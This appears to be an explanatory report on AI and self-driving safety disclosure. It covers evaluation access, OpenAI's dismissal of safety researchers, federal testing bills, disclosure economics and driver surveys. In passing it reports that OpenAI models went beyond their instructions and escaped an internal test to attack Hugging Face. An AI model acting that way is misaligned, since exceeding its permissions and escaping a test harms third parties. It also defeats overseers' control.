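The simulated network had no defenders watching for intruders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so the institute could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. The evaluation measured how well the model attacks when instructed to, not whether it would go beyond its instructions, as OpenAI's models did three months later.

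The evaluation is just as useful for its purpose despite those limits. The institute designed the tasks, ran them and published a result that gave Anthropic's customers and competitors reason to worry. Learning how often a model misbehaves inside the company would require a different kind of access, including access to records of internal use and to staff who are free to explain them.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

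OpenAI brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On October 9, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". Chan (2026) reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

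The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping advanced AI monitorable, and the researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The researchers feared that OpenAI's messages about the firings had made other employees less willing to disagree openly about safety.

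The public evidence can't settle who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while trying to give an evaluator useful information. Outsiders can't judge whether the rule was reasonable unless OpenAI explains, at least in general terms, which rule Korbak broke.

The dismissals came too late to affect METR's August report, but they could affect the next one. Even an evaluator that controls the text of its reports learns less if employees fear losing their jobs for talking to it. SB 53 protects some safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. It does not extend this protection to a researcher who tells an outside evaluator such as METR the same thing.

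### The federal proposals

No federal law yet requires outside testing of frontier models before release. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that by October companies had begun adopting President Trump's self-regulatory safety framework. States have gone further, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting.

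In *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the AI policy publication Transformer compared the three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest on approval by requiring developers to get permission before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block a model but would set no binding federal safety standards. The difference matters most when testing takes longer than planned, because a company that needs approval has to wait, while one that doesn't can release its model unless the regulator blocks it in time.

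The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would change access the most by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators could see problems before a model was ready for release and would depend less on what the company chose to send them. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

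Giving officials access to AI models would not by itself inform the public. The Dutch vehicle authority ran its own tests on Tesla's driving software and kept the results confidential. A federal regulator could do the same unless Congress required it to publish at least a summary.

### Objections to mandatory testing

Mandatory testing could help large companies by burdening smaller ones. An evaluation that cost $5 million a year would take 1% of revenue at a company with $500 million, but less than 0.01% of Anthropic's current annualized revenue. An expert quoted by Fortune suggested that OpenAI's call for stricter rules might help it keep its lead for this reason. Exempting small developers or paying for tests with public money would reduce the problem.

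Companies also worry about revealing trade secrets. SB 53 lets them black these out in published documents, but they must describe the kind of information removed and keep the full text for five years. These rules are stricter than those of the federal crash-report system, which has accepted entirely blank accounts of robotaxi crashes. A company would find it hard to argue that the number of times it lost control of its models is a trade secret.

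Security is a more serious objection to outside testing. A tester may need a version of the model without safeguards, which would be a powerful hacking tool if stolen, and giving more people access makes a leak more likely. Testing on the company's premises would limit this risk. Internal testing isn't safe either, since the models that attacked Hugging Face escaped from OpenAI's own test.

The hardest problem may be finding enough skilled regulators. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, says that early rules may lock in ineffective policies, while late ones leave people exposed. The report supports gathering more evidence first and says California needs more capacity to evaluate models.

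The report's list of contributors shows how few experts there are to hire. Since working on it, one contributor has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. A regulator that recruits from this group will get people who understand the models, but it will have to compete with the companies for them and manage conflicts of interest when they move between government and industry.

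## How readers interpret what a company leaves out

Many people interpret missing information more generously than theory predicts. In theory, readers would take a company's silence about safety as a sign of bad results, so the company should gain little by keeping quiet. But in a laboratory game designed to test the theory, players often guessed too favourably about information the other player had withheld. Surveys show that large minorities of drivers overestimate what systems such as Tesla's can do, and one experiment found that changing the name and emphasis can cause this even when no important fact is missing. Nobody seems to have run a similar study on AI benchmark scores.

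### Why silence should reveal bad results

The theory comes from two 1981 papers, Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*. Milgrom describes a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal any of them. He can't misreport them, because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or the law punishes false advertising. If reporting is free and the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer's best approach is "extreme skepticism", assuming that the missing data are very unfavourable. The salesman's best response is then to disclose everything.

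Suppose five firms each have a different safety grade, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Each firm knows its own grade and can publish it or say nothing. Readers know how the grades are spread, and they assign every silent firm the average grade of the silent group. A firm publishes if its grade is higher than that average.

| Firms still silent | Grade readers assign to them | Firms that gain by publishing |
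|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | None |

Each time the better firms publish, the average among those that haven't falls, which gives another firm a reason to publish. Economists call this unravelling. It ends when only the worst firm is silent, and readers know it is silent because it is the worst.

Readers should interpret vague claims in the same way, by assuming the least flattering meaning. If a firm says only that its grade is "at least 3", they should assume it is 3, since a firm with a 4 would have said so. By this logic, they should take Tesla's claim of "zero notable incidents" to mean that there were incidents Tesla didn't consider notable.

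Unravelling is complete only if publishing is free and readers can verify what a firm publishes, know that it has the data, and are sceptical enough about silence. Company safety figures often don't meet these conditions. Outsiders can't fully check Tesla's crash statistics, for instance, so even an accurate figure is less convincing than a published grade in the example.

### Why good firms may also stay silent

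The accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) that unravelling can stop early if disclosure harms the firm, for example by helping its competitors. Suppose publishing harms each of the five firms as much as a 1.2-grade drop in its rating would. When all five are silent and rated 3, only the firm graded 5 gains by publishing, because it ends up with the equivalent of 3.8. The average for the other four then falls to 2.5, so the firm graded 4 now gains by publishing too, with the equivalent of 2.8. The three firms still silent are then rated 2. The firm graded 3 would get only 1.8 by publishing, so it stays silent along with the two worse ones.

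Readers in this example are right on average, but they can't tell a mediocre firm from a dangerous one. They rate the firm graded 1 one grade too high and the firm graded 3 one grade too low. Self-driving and AI companies can point to real reasons to withhold information, including trade secrets and the risk that shareholders will sue over a half-truth. But these reasons can't always rule out disclosure, since Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of its crashes.

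Ronald Dye, another accounting researcher, examined doubt about whether a firm has any data in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose there are many firms, spread evenly over the five grades, and a share *p* of them have never measured their own safety. These firms have nothing to publish, and their average grade is 3. If the firms that do have data stay silent when their grade is *k* or lower, the average grade of all silent firms is

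[3*p* + (1 − *p*)(*k*/5)(*k* + 1)/2] / [*p* + (1 − *p*)(*k*/5)]

If half the firms have no data, unravelling stops at *k* = 2, so firms graded 1 or 2 stay silent and readers rate silent firms about 2.6. A firm that knows its grade is 1 gains 1.6 grades by staying silent, because readers can't tell it from the firms that have no data. If only one firm in ten lacks data, readers rate silent firms about 1.7, so a firm graded 2 does better to publish.

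A regulator can therefore make silence more revealing by requiring companies to collect data, even if they don't have to publish it. Tesla's explanation for not publishing a death rate, for example, is less convincing to a reader who knows that Tesla must report known deaths to the federal regulator. In the Netherlands, Tesla reports to the vehicle authority every month, so it can't plausibly say that it has no data.

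### An experiment on silence

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory with a game much like the five-firm example. One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to the receiver or show nothing, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. The sender earned more when the guess was high, and the receiver earned more when it was accurate.

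Showing the number cost nothing, and receivers knew that senders had seen it. If receivers had been sceptical enough, senders should have disclosed nearly every number above 1. Instead, they disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones because they correctly expected to benefit. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to guess, and those expectations were accurate on average.

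Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about withheld numbers. Jin and colleagues also asked players what they believed, and the answers matched the guesses closely. This suggests that receivers expected the withheld numbers to be better than they were, and weren't just guessing carelessly.

Unfavourable results can stay hidden if readers are even slightly too generous to firms that don't publish. Suppose readers rate every silent firm 2.5. Firms graded 1 and 2 then have no reason to publish, and because their true average is 1.5, readers overrate them by a full grade on average. These firms will keep their grades hidden unless readers change how they interpret silence.

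Receivers judged silence too generously when they did not get repeated feedback, so people can apparently learn to distrust it. But readers of company reports rarely get such feedback. An investor who sees a mileage chart that omits crashes is unlikely to learn the crash rate later. Cruise was an exception, because regulators forced disclosure of what its car did after hitting a pedestrian.

The experiment is a limited guide to how investors behave. Professional analysts have more money at stake than players in a laboratory, and they can ask questions. The Dutch and Swedish officials who received Tesla's figures could also ask for the underlying data. But many players misjudged what silence meant even though the game was much simpler than an earnings report.

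### Omissions that readers don't notice

Players in the experiment could see that the sender had shown them nothing. Omissions in company documents are often harder to spot. Tesla's quarterly deck doesn't have an empty row labelled "crashes", so a reader has to think of crashes before noticing that the deck leaves out the data.

Readers of federal crash reports can see when a company has withheld its account of a crash, because the standard form has a blank where the account would be. Tesla withheld all of its accounts of early robotaxi crashes, so a blank gives sceptical readers no reason to assume that a particular crash was worse than the others. They can still judge the decision to withhold every account, especially when a competitor publishes more.

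Selective disclosure can be hard to notice. In one version of Milgrom's model, the interested party reports the most favourable information and withholds the rest. Suppose a company runs ten tests, with results that fall at random between 0 and 100, and publishes only the best three. On average, those three will score 82, the other seven 36, and all ten 50. A reader who knows there were ten tests can allow for the selection, but one who thinks there were only three will take 82 as the company's average. Readers of Meta's Llama 4 announcement had the same problem because they didn't know about Meta's private variants.

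Standard forms help by making omissions visible as blanks, but people may still misinterpret the blanks. IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) gives a small example from driving. Eighty volunteers watched videos of a Mercedes dashboard with an icon that was green when the car had detected a vehicle ahead and grey when it had not. Almost everyone understood when the system had detected a vehicle, but most struggled to work out what was happening when the vehicle ahead was still out of range and undetected, even with some training.

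### What drivers infer from a name

Researchers have studied beliefs about supervised driving systems much more than beliefs about company statistics. The studies below examined product names, descriptions or owners' attitudes. None showed participants a mileage chart or crash rate, so they are indirect evidence of how investor-facing metrics affect readers.

*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020), the best-known survey of names for driving automation systems, interviewed a nationally representative sample of 2,005 US drivers by telephone in 2018. Each driver answered questions about two of five systems, chosen at random, and heard each system's name but not the carmaker's. IIHS reports that 48% of those asked about "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Six percent thought a nap would be acceptable with Autopilot,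 compared with 3% for the others.

About 800 people answered for each name, and the names were assigned at random, so neither chance nor differences between the groups can explain a gap of 15 points. But many people had probably heard of Autopilot from news about Tesla, so the survey measured the name and its reputation together. A name can also make people underestimate a system. Cadillac's Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that didn't warn drivers who let go of the wheel, yet at most a third of respondents thought it was safe to let go.

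Some owners also overestimate what their cars can do. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) surveyed 200 regular users of Super Cruise, 202 of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and 202 of Autopilot. According to IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, each with a margin of error of about four to seven points. All three groups said they were more likely to do things like eat or text with the system on than when driving unassisted.

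IIHS thinks marketing probably contributed to the differences, and notes that Super Cruise commercials showed drivers clapping along to a song. That is plausible, but the owners weren't assigned their cars at random. Super Cruise allowed hands-free driving for long periods while the other two systems did not, and the groups differed in age and sex. The survey is better evidence that the misunderstanding is common than that advertising caused it.

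IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a later survey that found more misunderstandings among drivers about how the systems work. The survey covered 1,260 regular users with cars from Ford, General Motors, Nissan and Tesla. Most owners of every brand thought their car would keep helping them stay in the lane while they steered, but only the Ford and Nissan systems did. Many owners whose systems required hands on the wheel also thought they could drive hands-free for extended periods.

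### What adding "(Supervised)" changed

The most detailed recent survey is in *What Does It Mean?* (Moss, Behailu and Jordan, 2026), a report by the polling company Ipsos for the UK Department for Transport. The survey asked 2,186 adults in March 2025 how much attention a person must pay when various systems are on. The correct answer for all five systems below was full attention. The last column is calculated from the others.

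| System name | Wrong | Correct | Don't know | Wrong, among those who gave an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Self-Driving | 44% | 33% | 23% | 57% |
| Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | 44% | 36% | 21% | 55% |
| Autopilot | 42% | 35% | 23% | 55% |
| SuperCruise | 30% | 34% | 36% | 47% |
| BlueCruise | 26% | 27% | 47% | 49% |

People gave the most wrong answers about Tesla's names, partly because fewer of them had any idea what the other names meant. Among those who gave an answer, the gap between Autopilot and BlueCruise shrinks from 16 points to about six.

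Adding "(Supervised)" cut the share of people who made the most dangerous mistake, thinking that no attention was needed, from 12% to 4%. But the share who thought a driver only had to be ready to take over in some situations rose from 32% to 39%, so the total share of wrong answers hardly changed. People learned from the extra word that the system needed a supervisor, but evidently not how closely to supervise it.

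People who had driven a car with some form of driver assistance were wrong about Full Self-Driving more often than other drivers (52% compared with 38%). Among the about 65 people who said they knew a great deal about self-driving cars, 59% were wrong. With so few people, that figure could be off by 12 points, but Moss and colleagues found the same pattern across many questions and called this group "The Confident but Mistaken". People who know less tend to answer "don't know", which doesn't count as wrong.

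Some people also erred on the side of caution. The Automated Lane Keeping System is a true self-driving feature that doesn't need constant attention, but 42% thought it did. The public seems confused about driving systems in general, so it would be unfair to blame Tesla for all of the errors. But Tesla's choice of words is a particular problem. Smith (2025), in *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving*, documents a broad consensus among developers and regulators, including Tesla, that "self-driving" applies only to a system whose user doesn't need to pay attention, so someone who reads "Full Self-Driving" that way is using the industry's own definition.

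### The same facts with a different emphasis

An experiment in the AAA Foundation's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020) gives stronger evidence that information from a company can cause such mistakes. The researchers taught 90 drivers who had never used this kind of system about Cadillac's Super Cruise, under one of two invented names. Half learned about "AutonoDrive", in training that stressed the system's abilities and convenience, and half about "DriveAssist", in training that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. Neither version contained a false statement or left out important safety information.

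The AutonoDrive group was significantly more likely to believe that the system would respond to hazards such as a construction worker standing in the road, although they had been explicitly told in training that it would not. Participants then drove about 31 miles on a highway with a researcher beside them. The AutonoDrive group spent more time with their hands off the wheel and feet away from the pedals. When the system unexpectedly switched off, they were more likely to take at least five seconds to respond, long enough for a car at 60 mph to travel 440 feet.

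Many of the differences in belief persisted after the drive, and some grew. Drivers don't learn about hazards the system can't handle from a trip on which nothing goes wrong.

The experiment changed the name and the emphasis together, so it can't show which mattered more. It was also small, and the participants were beginners. But it goes beyond Grossman's and Milgrom's models of disclosure, in which readers who receive all the facts draw the right conclusion. The participants received all the important facts and still came away with different beliefs. A warning at the start of an earnings call or a sentence on a website may therefore do little to offset a presentation that is mostly about capability.

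Trust also doesn't necessarily follow the best safety evidence. AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) used annual surveys of US drivers with at least some familiarity with the technology. Respondents came to trust supervised systems more and consider them safer, but became less comfortable with fully automated robotaxis. Yet the evidence that Waymo's driverless cars cause fewer injuries is much stronger than the evidence for any supervised system. The surveys don't establish why opinions changed. Drivers may have used assistance features in their own cars, while most knew robotaxis only from the news, including coverage of the Cruise crash.

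### The missing evidence on AI benchmarks

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a high benchmark score makes people think an AI model is safer. Polls measure how much people trust AI in general, but they can't isolate the effect of a launch announcement. Researchers could easily adapt the AAA Foundation's design by giving two groups the same facts about a model, stressing capability scores to one and known failures to the other, and then measuring how often each group checked the model's answers.

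Evidence from investors is also limited. Share prices can show whether a launch changed expected profits, but not what shareholders believed about safety. In January 2025, for example, Nvidia's shares fell about 17% in a day, mainly because investors worried that a cheap, capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek would reduce future demand for Nvidia's chips. Launch posts also combine scores with prices and new features, so it is hard to tell which of them moved the share price.

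For most of this period, the leading independent developers had no publicly traded shares to study. Anthropic's began trading only in November 2026, after it launched Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI is still private. PitchBook's note on Anthropic used benchmark scores as evidence of a commercial advantage, so it doesn't show that investors mistake capability for safety.

The driving studies make it plausible that launch scores influence beliefs about safety, but the size of any effect is unknown. Chatbot users get much more feedback than drivers because they may see a model make mistakes every day. That could make them more sceptical of a high score, or lead them to trust the model too much on subjects where they can't recognise a mistake.

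### Wrong estimates, false precision and misplaced attention

A company figure can mislead readers in several ways, and each needs a different correction. The simplest is a wrong estimate, which a better comparison can correct. For example, someone who accepts Tesla's sevenfold claim will expect far more from Full Self-Driving (FSD) than the roughly twofold difference on matched roads supports. The drivers who thought FSD needed little attention made this kind of error, and so did the players who guessed too high in the experiment.

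Readers can also be too sure of a sound estimate. Cruise's claim of 74% fewer collisions with a meaningful risk of injury may have been the best estimate available in 2023, but it depended on only about three collisions. A city that wanted at least a 50% reduction before allowing more cars would have been wrong to treat the question as settled. Publishing the number of events and the range of uncertainty would help. The surveys asked drivers what they believed but not how wide a range they considered possible, so they provide no evidence on this problem. The "Confident but Mistaken" group had a different problem, since they were sure of wrong answers.

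The hardest effect to detect is that a metric can draw investors' attention away from safety. An investor who knows that Waymo provides 500,000 rides a week, or that a model scored 49.1% on a coding test, may fully understand the figure and have no false belief about safety, but not have asked about crashes or misuse. The figure is already correct, so the investor needs a second one, such as crashes per mile or how often a model acts outside its instructions, preferably next to the first.

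Being sceptical about what a company leaves out does little to protect readers here, because they must first notice that something is missing. A survey could measure this problem by showing people a company's figures and asking what else they would want to know before using the product or allowing it on the road, but none of the studies of drivers included that question.
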